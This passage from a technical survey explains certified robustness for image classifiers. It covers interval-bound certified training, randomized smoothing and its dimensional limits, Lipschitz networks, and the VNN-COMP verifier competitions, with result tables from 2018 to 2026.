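Here τ is the radius of the small box, and L_IBP(x′, y, τ) is the worst-case loss that IBP computes for a box of radius τ around x′. An attack searches for the centre x′, which must lie within ε − τ of x so that the small box stays inside the permitted region. In the toy network, with ε = 1, the attack would place the centre at x1 = 1 − τ and x2 = 0, and the interval bound becomes 0.5 − 2τ. This equals the ordinary IBP bound of −1.5 at τ = 1, rises to 0 at τ = 0.25, and approaches the true minimum of 0.5 as τ shrinks.

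MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, simply takes a weighted average of the two losses:

L_MTL-IBP = α·L_IBP + (1 − α)·L_adv

L_adv is the loss on the adversarial example. The toy network's loss with α = 0.05 is 0.54, compared with 1.70 for IBP alone. Values of α this small are realistic. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tried eight values between 0.0005 and 0.05 in a closely related loss on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Lowering α improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. It also improved certified accuracy at first, but certified accuracy fell sharply once α became too small.

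The SABR and MTL-IBP losses may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so neither guarantees robustness during training. The certificates are still valid because they come from a sound verifier run after training, whose soundness doesn't depend on how the network was trained.

Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, replaces L_adv with a comparison between two networks. An adversarially trained "teacher" classifies the unaltered image, and the new network learns to give the same class probabilities on the attacked image. Ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger margin, whereas AD-CERT's target is finite. Melis and colleagues suggest that this may make the loss smoother, but they did not test that explanation separately.

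### Why do looser bounds train better?

Networks trained with plain IBP have usually had higher standard and certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter linear relaxations. This is surprising because tighter bounds overestimate the worst-case loss less, and so should interfere less with learning. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) explained the result by two other properties of the relaxations, continuity and sensitivity. If a relaxation is continuous, a small change to the weights never makes the bound jump. If it is highly sensitive, the loss tends to have many local minima, where training can get stuck.

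CROWN's rule for choosing slopes illustrates the problem with continuity. If a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 1.01, the rule sets the lower line to z, which equals −1 at the left end. If a tiny change to the weights reduces the upper limit to 0.99, the rule sets the lower line to 0, and the bound at the left end jumps by 1. IBP's limits don't jump like this because they are computed from sums, absolute values and max(0, ·), which are all continuous.

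The 2021 paper compared many relaxations, and its results fit this explanation. But when it tried to repair the unfavourable properties of existing relaxations, improving one often made another worse, which makes it hard to isolate a cause. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tests the explanation more directly. If the jagged loss is the obstacle, smoothing it should make tight relaxations usable for training, and the paper reports that it does. This is good evidence for the explanation, but it hasn't yet changed practice, since the leading methods of 2026 still rely on IBP.

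Other evidence suggests that continuity and sensitivity are only part of the explanation. How loose IBP is depends on the network, and training can make the intervals tight. Melis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mao and colleagues, which found that IBP training has this effect and that training with other relaxations doesn't. The gap of half a percentage point between intervals and an exact solver at 8/255 is consistent with this. A relaxation that is loose on ordinary networks may therefore be nearly exact on networks trained with it.

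Tightness also matters more at small radii. Gowal and colleagues' IBP networks did worse than the older, tighter method in only one setting, CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found a similar pattern when they tuned CROWN-IBP automatically. At 2/255, the best certified accuracy came from keeping a substantial share of the CROWN bound until the end of training, while at 8/255 that share had to be reduced almost to zero. The explanation from 2021 probably accounts for much of the difficulty of training with tight bounds, but IBP's advantage also depends on the radius.

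### Certified accuracy from 2018 to 2026

Most papers use a seven-layer convolutional network, CNN-7, on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, so readers can follow their results over time. Mao, Balauca and Vechev retuned several older methods under common conditions for CTBench, a library they published in 2025, and Melis and colleagues reproduce its results. The VNN-COMP 2026 networks belong to the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, which Konstantin Kaulen proposed. Each pair of numbers in the table gives standard accuracy (on unaltered images) and then certified accuracy, in percent. The 2018 row gives only certified accuracy, and the 2018 and 2022 rows cover only CIFAR-10.

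| Year | Method and source | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 50.02 | 32.04 | |
| 2022 | SABR, *Certified Training* | 79.52 / 62.57 | 52.00 / 35.25 | |
| 2025 | IBP, retuned in CTBench | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| 2025 | SABR, retuned in CTBench | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
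| 2025 | MTL-IBP, retuned in CTBench | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| 2026 | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP, CNN-7, Ladner and colleagues | 83.54 / 66.04 | 57.19 / 35.49 | 41.21 / 27.81 |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP, wider CNN-7, Ladner and colleagues | 85.37 / 60.28 | 57.74 / 34.60 | 41.89 / 28.35 |

At 8/255, certified accuracy has levelled off. The best result in the table is only 0.6 points above SABR's from 2022 and 0.6 points above that of carefully tuned plain IBP, a method from 2018. Kaulen and colleagues likewise conclude that progress at larger radii "has stalled". Standard accuracy at this radius is still rising. The MTL-IBP network from VNN-COMP 2026 classifies 57% of unaltered images correctly, almost nine points more than the retuned IBP network, and has about the same certified accuracy.

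Progress at 2/255 has slowed. Certified accuracy rose by 12.5 points between 2018 and 2022 and another 3.5 by 2026, and standard accuracy also rose in the later period. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP improved greatly on older methods. The best result since then has added only 0.6 points of certified accuracy but about six points of standard accuracy.

Of the networks Melis and colleagues list at 8/255, an older one, SortNet, has the highest certified accuracy, 40.39%, with 54.84% standard accuracy. SortNet doesn't use ReLUs, and its specialised architecture is 1-Lipschitz, so its output can never change by more than its input does. This makes large radii easier to certify, but at 2/255 SortNet certified only 56.94%, about nine points less than the best ReLU network. The plateau at 8/255 may therefore be partly a limit of ReLU networks trained with intervals, rather than of certified training in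 general.

Differences of a point or less in the table mean little, because the results depend heavily on tuning. Each method has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, and most papers report a single compromise. Kaulen and colleagues instead used an optimiser to search for the best compromises across the whole range, with 300 trials per benchmark. For nearly all the published results, it found better settings. The tuned CROWN-IBP networks, for example, gained almost six points of standard accuracy at 2/255. At 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP were best when the priority was standard accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP when it was certified accuracy, though all four were close.

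Researchers also commonly tune their methods on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues followed this "clearly problematic practice" to compare their results with earlier ones, then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with tuning on separate images. Every set of trade-offs became worse. The published accuracies therefore probably overestimate accuracy on new images, which makes small gains harder to trust.

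Reproductions can differ by even more. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist, another method that learns from an adversarially trained teacher, in their own set-up and obtained a certified accuracy of 59.80% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with the 64.60% its inventor reported. They acknowledge that more tuning of the method and its teacher might close part of the gap.

### What the proofs cost in accuracy

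Adversarial training without proofs gives higher accuracy than certified training. Melis and colleagues compared their certified networks with the adversarially trained teachers, which have the same architecture, and measured accuracy under attack with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Images and radius | Training | Standard | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
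| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | adversarial | 46.78 | 33.16 | about 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

"About 0" is an extrapolation from a small test. For each teacher, Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it verified none of them. The teachers may be robust on many images, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable amount of computing time.

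Certified networks lose accuracy, and the size of the loss depends on the radius. On TinyImageNet, the certified network lost about seven points of standard accuracy and two points under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it lost 20 points of standard accuracy and five under attack. A larger network can widen this gap. No network in either table has a certified accuracy at 8/255 as high as the 47% accuracy under attack that adversarial training achieved in 2018.

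Attacks on the AD-CERT network at 8/255 left 36.69% of images correctly classified, and the verifier certified 35.84%. Even a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 percentage points, so any large gain at this radius must come from training a more robust network.

### Proofs that run out of time

Certified training makes verification much easier, but some proofs are still very slow. For the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of the six MTL-IBP networks in the first table, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 problems, 2,994 (5%) were still undecided at the limit, and these alone took more than 800 hours of computation.

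About 70% of the timeouts came from the two CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255, with 658 for the ordinary CNN-7 and 1,433 for the wider one. If every undecided image were robust, the wider network's certified accuracy would rise from 60.3% to 74.6%, and the ordinary network's from 66.0% to 72.6%. The wider network might therefore be more robust, even though it has fewer certificates. At 8/255 the ordinary network had only 134 timeouts, and settling all of them would raise its certified accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

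Kaulen's proposal for the benchmark describes complete verification as a major bottleneck for further progress. In his tuning study with Shavit and Hoos, however, cutting the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds did not change the best compromises between standard and certified accuracy. It reduced the total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours. Long time limits therefore matter little for comparing training methods, but they do matter to someone who needs a certificate for a particular image. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for networks that need little computation to verify, instead of gaining a few more certificates through longer runs. They also warn that the computing requirements could restrict this research to well-equipped groups.

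The competition benchmark is a sample of 60 problems, ten from each network. From each network, Kaulen drew two problems that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that had taken it between 10 and 100 seconds, three that had taken longer, and three that had timed out at 1,000 seconds. The competition allows six hours for the whole set, an average of six minutes per problem, so a tool can solve the 18 that timed out only if its methods are substantially better than the ones Kaulen started with.

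## How does randomized smoothing certify large networks, and where does it stop?

Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of it. The certificate depends only on the vote and the known distribution of the noise, so the network can have any size and design. Bound propagation and certified training, by contrast, work on the network's internal structure, and the proofs that ran out of time in the previous section were for networks of only seven layers. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

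### An idea from privacy research

The first certificates of this kind came from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database without revealing any one person's record. A randomized computation A is differentially private if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P(A(d) in S) ≤ e^a · P(A(d′) in S) + b

Smaller constants a and b, which privacy researchers write as ε and δ, give a stronger guarantee. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis et al., 2018) treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. If changing a few records barely affects the results, then changing a few pixels barely affects the classification. The same reasoning works for small l2 changes to all the pixels.

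Their system, PixelDP, averages the network's class scores, each between 0 and 1, over the noise. Suppose the top class has an average score of s₁ and the runner-up s₂. The inequality also holds for averages, so an attacker can lower s₁ to (s₁ − b)/e^a at worst and raise s₂ to e^a·s₂ + b at most. The decision is safe if the first number is still the larger, which means

s₁ > e^(2a)·s₂ + (1 + e^a)·b

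With a = 0.5, b = 0.01 and scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the right side is 0.57, which is below 0.8, so the certificate holds. The noise must grow in proportion to the size of the change the certificate should cover.

Lecuyer and colleagues applied this to Google's Inception network for ImageNet, which was much larger than the networks other certified defences could then handle. But the certificates were weak, with a certified accuracy of 16% at an l2 radius of 0.5. The constants a and b describe the noise only roughly, so the bound certifies less than a full description of the noise would allow. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) measured this loss on CIFAR-10 with two small transformers of the same design, both of which classified about 81% of images correctly. At a radius of 0.05, the privacy bound certified 51.65% of the images, and the smoothing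 bound that replaced it in 2019 certified 75.75%.

### Deriving the radius

Cohen and colleagues derived that newer bound. They start with any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f is most likely to choose when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every input value. For an input x, p_A is the probability that f chooses the top class A on noisy copies of x, and p_B is the probability that it chooses the runner-up B.

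If an attacker adds a change v to the input, the noisy copies are centred on x + v instead of x, and we need to know how far p_A can fall. We know only f's probabilities around x, so we must assume the worst f that fits them.

At any point z, the ratio of the new probability density to the old one is

exp( v·(z − x)/σ² − ‖v‖²/(2σ²) )

where ‖v‖ is the l2 length of the change. The ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of v. Points far back against that direction lose the most probability when the centre moves. The least favourable f therefore places class A on exactly those points, in a region with a flat boundary at right angles to v. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.

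In the direction of v, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional bell curve. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. To contain a probability of p_A, the region must extend σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. When the centre moves forward by ‖v‖, the probability of class A falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖/σ )

The same argument for class B, with the region placed at the opposite end, shows that its probability can rise to at most

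Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖v‖/σ )

Since Φ is an increasing function, class A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖/σ is larger than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖v‖/σ. Solving for ‖v‖ gives the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Practitioners usually treat all the other classes as a single class with p_B = 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. An attacker who changes the input by a distance of 0.5 can reduce the top class's share to no lower than 61%.

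The two-class form loses information when the votes are spread over many classes. If p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.2, it certifies nothing, because A has no majority, while the full formula gives a radius of 0.15. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this matters most at high noise levels, where votes are more scattered.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight. For any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same probabilities would make g change its decision. But a particular network may be robust well beyond its certified radius. Suppose f has a single input, σ is 1, and f chooses class B between −0.61 and 0.61 and class A everywhere else. At 0, A gets 54% of the votes, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But B's interval is too narrow to contain half of the noise around any input, so g always chooses A and is robust at any distance.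 For a linear classifier, however, smoothing doesn't change the decision and the formula gives the true l2 radius.

### Sampling and abstaining

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on an estimate from random samples. Cohen and colleagues' procedure first classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class. It then classifies 100,000 fresh copies and counts the votes for that class. Using separate samples prevents a lucky guess from inflating the count. From the count, it uses the standard Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a lower limit for p_A that is wrong with probability at most 0.001. If this limit is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

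More samples bring the lower limit closer to the observed share. With σ = 0.5, if 90 of 100 copies vote for a class, the lower limit is about 0.775 and the radius is 0.38. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies do, the limit is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, close to the 0.64 that a limit of 0.9 would give.

Sampling also caps the radius. If all n copies agree, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for 100,000 copies. With σ = 0.5, the radius therefore cannot exceed about 1.9, however robust the classifier is. Using 10,000 copies lowers the cap to 1.6 and using a million raises it to only 2.2, so a much larger radius needs more noise.

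On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds to make a prediction from 100 noisy copies of an image, but 110 seconds to certify one image. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. The certificate rules out a different answer within its radius, but an attacker can still cause an abstention there by choosing a change that leaves the top class barely ahead. The certificate also doesn't show that the input was unaltered, since an attacker may submit an image that is certified for the wrong class.

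### ImageNet from 2018 to 2026

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificate is useful only if that classifier still classifies the noisy copies correctly. A full-size ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical l2 length of about 97, almost 200 times the radius of 0.5 that it certifies. A network trained only on clean photographs does badly on such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones.

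*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a network that removes noise in front of an existing classifier, which could then be certified without retraining. However, the denoisers available at the time were not very good. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

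A diffusion model learns from images of the form √α·x + √(1 − α)·noise, where α shrinks as the noise increases. To match this to the noise used in smoothing, Carlini and colleagues chose the step at which (1 − α)/α equals σ² and multiplied the noisy image by √α. With σ = 0.5, α is 0.8. They ran the model only once for each noisy copy, because repeated steps added details that were not in the original photograph and misled the classifier. The classifier was an ordinary network with 88.6% accuracy on unaltered images, and they retrained neither it nor the diffusion model.

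The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent, as Carlini and colleagues collected it. Each method could use its best noise level for each radius. The fourth row gives the best result in each column among classifiers trained specially for smoothing.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, Lecuyer and colleagues | 16.0 | | | | |
| Gaussian smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
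| Trained denoiser, *Denoised Smoothing* | 33.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | | |
| Best specially trained classifier by 2022 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

At a radius of 0.5, the diffusion denoiser beat the best earlier method by 14 points. The two were about equal at 1.5 and 2.0, and the denoiser was 10 points behind at 3.0. Carlini and colleagues suspect that at high noise levels the diffusion model fills in content from the wrong class. They tested 1,000 images, so a difference of two or three points could be due to chance.

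Some of the gain comes from training the classifier on extra images. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network trained without them reached 55.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 63.0% for a network trained with them. But after a little further training on denoised images, the network without extra images reached 63.8%, so much of the improvement comes from better denoising.

Later papers have mostly refined this recipe. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) retrained the classifier on denoised images, leaving out those in which the denoiser had added content not in the original. It reported the best results of any denoising method at every radius on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traced part of the weakness at large radii to errors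 in the diffusion model's noise estimates, which retraining the classifier can partly correct. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) kept the 2022 set-up for ImageNet and outperformed it only at high noise levels.

A more basic problem is that one noise level must serve every image. Carlini and colleagues' full results show the compromise:

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
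|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

Certified accuracy drops to zero at large radii because, with 10,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5. More noise raises this limit but lowers accuracy at smaller radii.

Too much noise can also shrink the radius. Suppose class A occupies only the interval from −1 to 1 and the input is at 0. With exact probabilities, the radius is 0.85 for σ = 0.5 and 0.48 for σ = 1. With σ = 1.5, class A loses its majority even at the centre of the interval. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that this effect gets worse as the number of dimensions grows.

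Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let the noise level vary from image to image. An attacker's change to the image might also change the noise level and invalidate the proof, but they show that the certificate still holds if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region. To ensure this, a second smoothed classifier, with its own certified radius, predicts the best noise level for each image. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error probabilities add. On ImageNet, they report relative gains in certified accuracy of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, for about 60% more computation per prediction. No later gain at radius 0.5 has matched the one in 2022, when certified accuracy rose from 57% to 71.1%, a relative gain of 25%.

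### What an l2 radius is worth on a large image

Gaussian smoothing certifies l2 changes, while the certified training of the previous section aimed at l-infinity changes. Changing each of d values by at most r produces an l2 length of at most r√d, so an l2 radius of R guarantees an l-infinity radius of R/√d. For a full-size ImageNet input, √d is 388, and an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.0013, or about 0.33/255, which is less than one brightness step per pixel. Covering 8/255 would require an l2 radius of 12.2.

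Converting an l2 radius to an l-infinity radius shrinks it less for small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an l-infinity radius of 2.3/255. At that l2 radius, Carlini and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 classifier had a certified accuracy of 65.5%, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 91.2%. The leading 2026 result for certified training at 2/255 is similar, with 66.0% certified accuracy and 83.5% standard accuracy, but the smoothed classifier used extra data and its certificates hold only with high probability. An l-infinity radius of 8/255 requires an l2 radius of 1.74. Carlini and colleagues' certified accuracy had already fallen to 35.5% at an l2 radius of 1.0, so certified training, at just under 36% for 8/255, is probably well ahead.

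Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other distances, as Gaussian noise suits l2. Three papers of early 2020 showed that for l-infinity the prospects are poor. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied a large family of distributions that add independent noise to each value. For any l_p distance with p above 2, they proved that the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as

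1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

As p grows towards infinity, this becomes 1/√d, the same loss as converting from l2. They showed that the Gaussian is the best choice, up to a constant factor, within a family of bell-shaped distributions that includes it. Uniform noise makes the radius shrink even faster as d grows.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that certifying an l-infinity radius r requires noise with a standard deviation proportional to r√d on almost every pixel, where d is the number of input dimensions. This holds for any noise distribution. For a radius of 8/255 on ImageNet, r√d is about 12 times the full range from black to white, and noise that large would hide the image. The exact amount required also depends on the gap between the top two scores.

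Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved a limit on any method that uses only the votes. In high dimensions, such a method can't achieve useful certified accuracy at radii above the order of

min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2))

For l-infinity this is again 1/√d, and for l2 it is a constant.

These proofs depend on smoothing assuming very little about the network. Blum and colleagues require the noise to work for every possible base classifier, and Yang and colleagues let the verifier see only the class counts. A method that used more information about the network would fall outside these assumptions, but it would lose some of the simplicity that lets smoothing work on any network.

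High resolution partly offsets the loss. If a photograph is enlarged from 56 to 224 pixels across, each original pixel becomes a block of 16, and averaging the block cuts the noise to a quarter. As Cohen and colleagues pointed out, larger images can therefore tolerate more noise. Experiments partly support this. At σ = 1.0, Carlini and colleagues' classifier was right on 60% of ImageNet photographs in a thousand classes, while their CIFAR-10 classifier without further training was right on only 49.5% with ten classes. But certifying 8/255 would take a radius of 12.2, which requires a σ of about 3.2 even with 100,000 unanimous votes.

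For Gaussian noise, a bound quoted in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) limits the l2 radius to about 5σ in any dimension. Some papers, including this one, claim that the radius also shrinks with dimension. The bound is 5/√d times the distance within which a given share of the noise falls, but that distance is about σ√d, so the dimension cancels. The practical cap from sampling is lower, at 3.8σ for 100,000 copies.

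### The cost of certificates and attempts to cut it

Certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set at 110 seconds each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). Diffusion models are slower still. Carlini and colleagues report that one pass through the denoiser and classifier takes 1.5 seconds per image, in batches of 32. 10,000 passes would take about eight minutes if that is the time for a whole batch, or about four hours if it is the time for each copy.

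The copies can run in parallel, which helps a data centre more than a robot or a car. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the noisy passes with a calculation. The method approximates the network near the input by a linear function, works out how the noise would spread its scores, and samples from a simple distribution fitted to the result. On small edge computers this was up to 494 times as fast, and Lin and colleagues also report stronger certificates. But the statistical bound covers only the samples from the fitted distribution, so if the linear approximation is poor, p_A for the real network may be lower than the bound. They offer a theoretical justification, but the method loses the main advantage of smoothing, that it requires no assumptions about the network.

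*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the share of votes for each class, then corrects its errors using a set of test cases, a step called conformal calibration. This normally gives guarantees that hold on average over inputs like those test cases, but an attacker can choose inputs unlike them. Ordinary smoothing is safer in this respect because the same limit on the chance of error applies to every input.

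### A misleading average

Many papers compare smoothed classifiers by average certified radius, the mean radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily high score. For example, a classifier that calls every CIFAR-10 image a cat is right 10% of the time, and its votes are always unanimous. With 100,000 samples, its average certified radius is 0.1 × 3.8σ, which grows without limit as σ increases.

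The average also rewards improvement on images that are already easy. With σ = 0.5, raising p_A from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 0.31 to an image's radius. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 on a hard image adds only 0.13, although no certificate is possible until p_A exceeds 0.5. The 2024 paper found that existing training methods had improved the average while consistently making classifiers less robust on hard images. It matched or beat the best published averages on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones. It recommends reporting the whole distribution of p_A instead of the average. Certified accuracy at several radii, read together with standard accuracy, largely avoids this problem, so the tables above use it.

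### Networks that need only one pass

Lipschitz-bounded networks certify l2 changes without sampling. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never moves by more than K times the distance that its input moves. If a network's vector of scores has constant K in the l2 distance, a change of length r moves the vector by at most Kr. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2·Kr, so the decision holds within

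R = margin / (√2·K)

A network with K = 1 and a margin of 1 has a certified radius of 0.71. The certificate takes one ordinary pass through the network, and it holds with certainty.

K is hard to keep small. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, and in an ordinary network this product becomes very large. With 20 layers of constant 1.5 each, it is over 3,000. Designers therefore build each layer to have a constant of at most 1, for example by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. SortNet, which had the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in the previous section, follows the same principle.

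Smoothing is closely related to Lipschitz networks. After Cohen and colleagues circulated their proof, other researchers showed that averaging any function with values between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise and then applying Φ⁻¹ gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1/σ. Smoothing therefore gives an existing classifier a Lipschitz bound by averaging, while a Lipschitz network has one by construction.

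Restricting every layer reduces accuracy and flexibility. Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Lipschitz methods can be ten times as fast as smoothing, but support fewer architectures and often produce smaller certificates. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has since scaled them up. It updates weights directly within the set of orthogonal matrices, and mixes information between parts of the image by shifting values sideways instead of using convolutions. Networks of this design with one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. This result doesn't show that Lipschitz networks have caught up with smoothing, because it compares them only with each other.

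The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a decade of work that has narrowed the gap between the robustness Lipschitz networks guarantee and the robustness measured under attack. These networks certify a decision in a single pass, while smoothing takes 10,000. That is a large advantage for a device that must certify each decision as it makes it. However, the conversion between distances applies to both methods. On a full-size ImageNet photograph, an l2 radius of 1 guarantees robustness to changes of less than one brightness step per pixel when every pixel can change.

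## What have the verification competitions measured since 2020?

Developers usually test their verifiers on their own hardware with settings they tuned themselves, so their published results are hard to compare. VNN-COMP runs the tools on the same problems under the same conditions every year. According to its website, the competition grew out of a 2019 workshop at an artificial intelligence symposium.

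### The rules

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Networks are stored in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. Properties are written in VNN-LIB, a language for stating inequalities on a network's inputs and outputs.

A VNN-LIB file states the conditions that a counterexample to the property must meet. For the toy network used earlier to explain bound propagation, these would be that x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1 and that the margin is at most 0. A verifier returns "unsat" if it shows that no input meets the conditions, which proves the property. If it finds such an input, it returns "sat" and must supply the input. For a classifier with ten classes, the file lists nine alternatives, one for each incorrect class that might score at least as high as the correct one.

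The organisers run all the tools on Amazon cloud machines. Each team chooses one of three machines that cost the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU. The other two have fewer processors and each have one GPU, with 16 GB of memory on one machine and 24 GB on the other. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used the machine with the larger GPU. The time limits for a benchmark's instances may total at most six hours, for example 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each.

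A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150 points, which cancels 15 correct ones, and a timeout earns nothing. The organisers then scale the points for each benchmark:

score = 100 × (tool's points) / (best tool's points)

A negative total counts as 0. A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores, so each benchmark has the same weight. Without equal weighting, safeNLP, a set of 1,080 small text-classification problems, would have made up almost a third of the main ranking in 2026.

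Entrants can propose benchmarks and vote on them. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the entrants choose, and the rest form an extended track with its own ranking. A team can therefore propose problems that suit its own tool. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track, one of them with outside collaborators, although for three of the seven it removed the instances that CROWN could easily prove without splitting.

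### The editions from 2020 to 2026

The 2020 edition had no common file formats. The table lists the later editions and, from 2022, how many benchmarks each had. From 2024, the first number is for the regular track and the second for the extended track.

| Year | Teams | Benchmarks | Held at | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 | | FoMLAS workshop | ONNX and VNN-LIB become standard |
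| 2022 | 11 | 12 | FoMLAS workshop | VGGNet16, with 138 million parameters, joins the benchmarks |
| 2023 | 7 | 10 scored, 4 unscored | FoMLAS workshop | the penalty for a wrong answer rises to 150 points |
| 2024 | 8 | 12 + 8 | SAIV symposium | two tracks |
| 2025 | 8 | 16 + 9 | SAIV symposium | no more bonus points for speed |
| 2026 | 11 | 24 + 6 | SAIV symposium | VNN-LIB 2.0 and stricter checks on counterexamples |

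FoMLAS is a workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems, and SAIV is the Symposium on AI Verification. Both took place alongside CAV, a leading conference on computer-aided verification. α,β-CROWN won all six of these editions of the competition.

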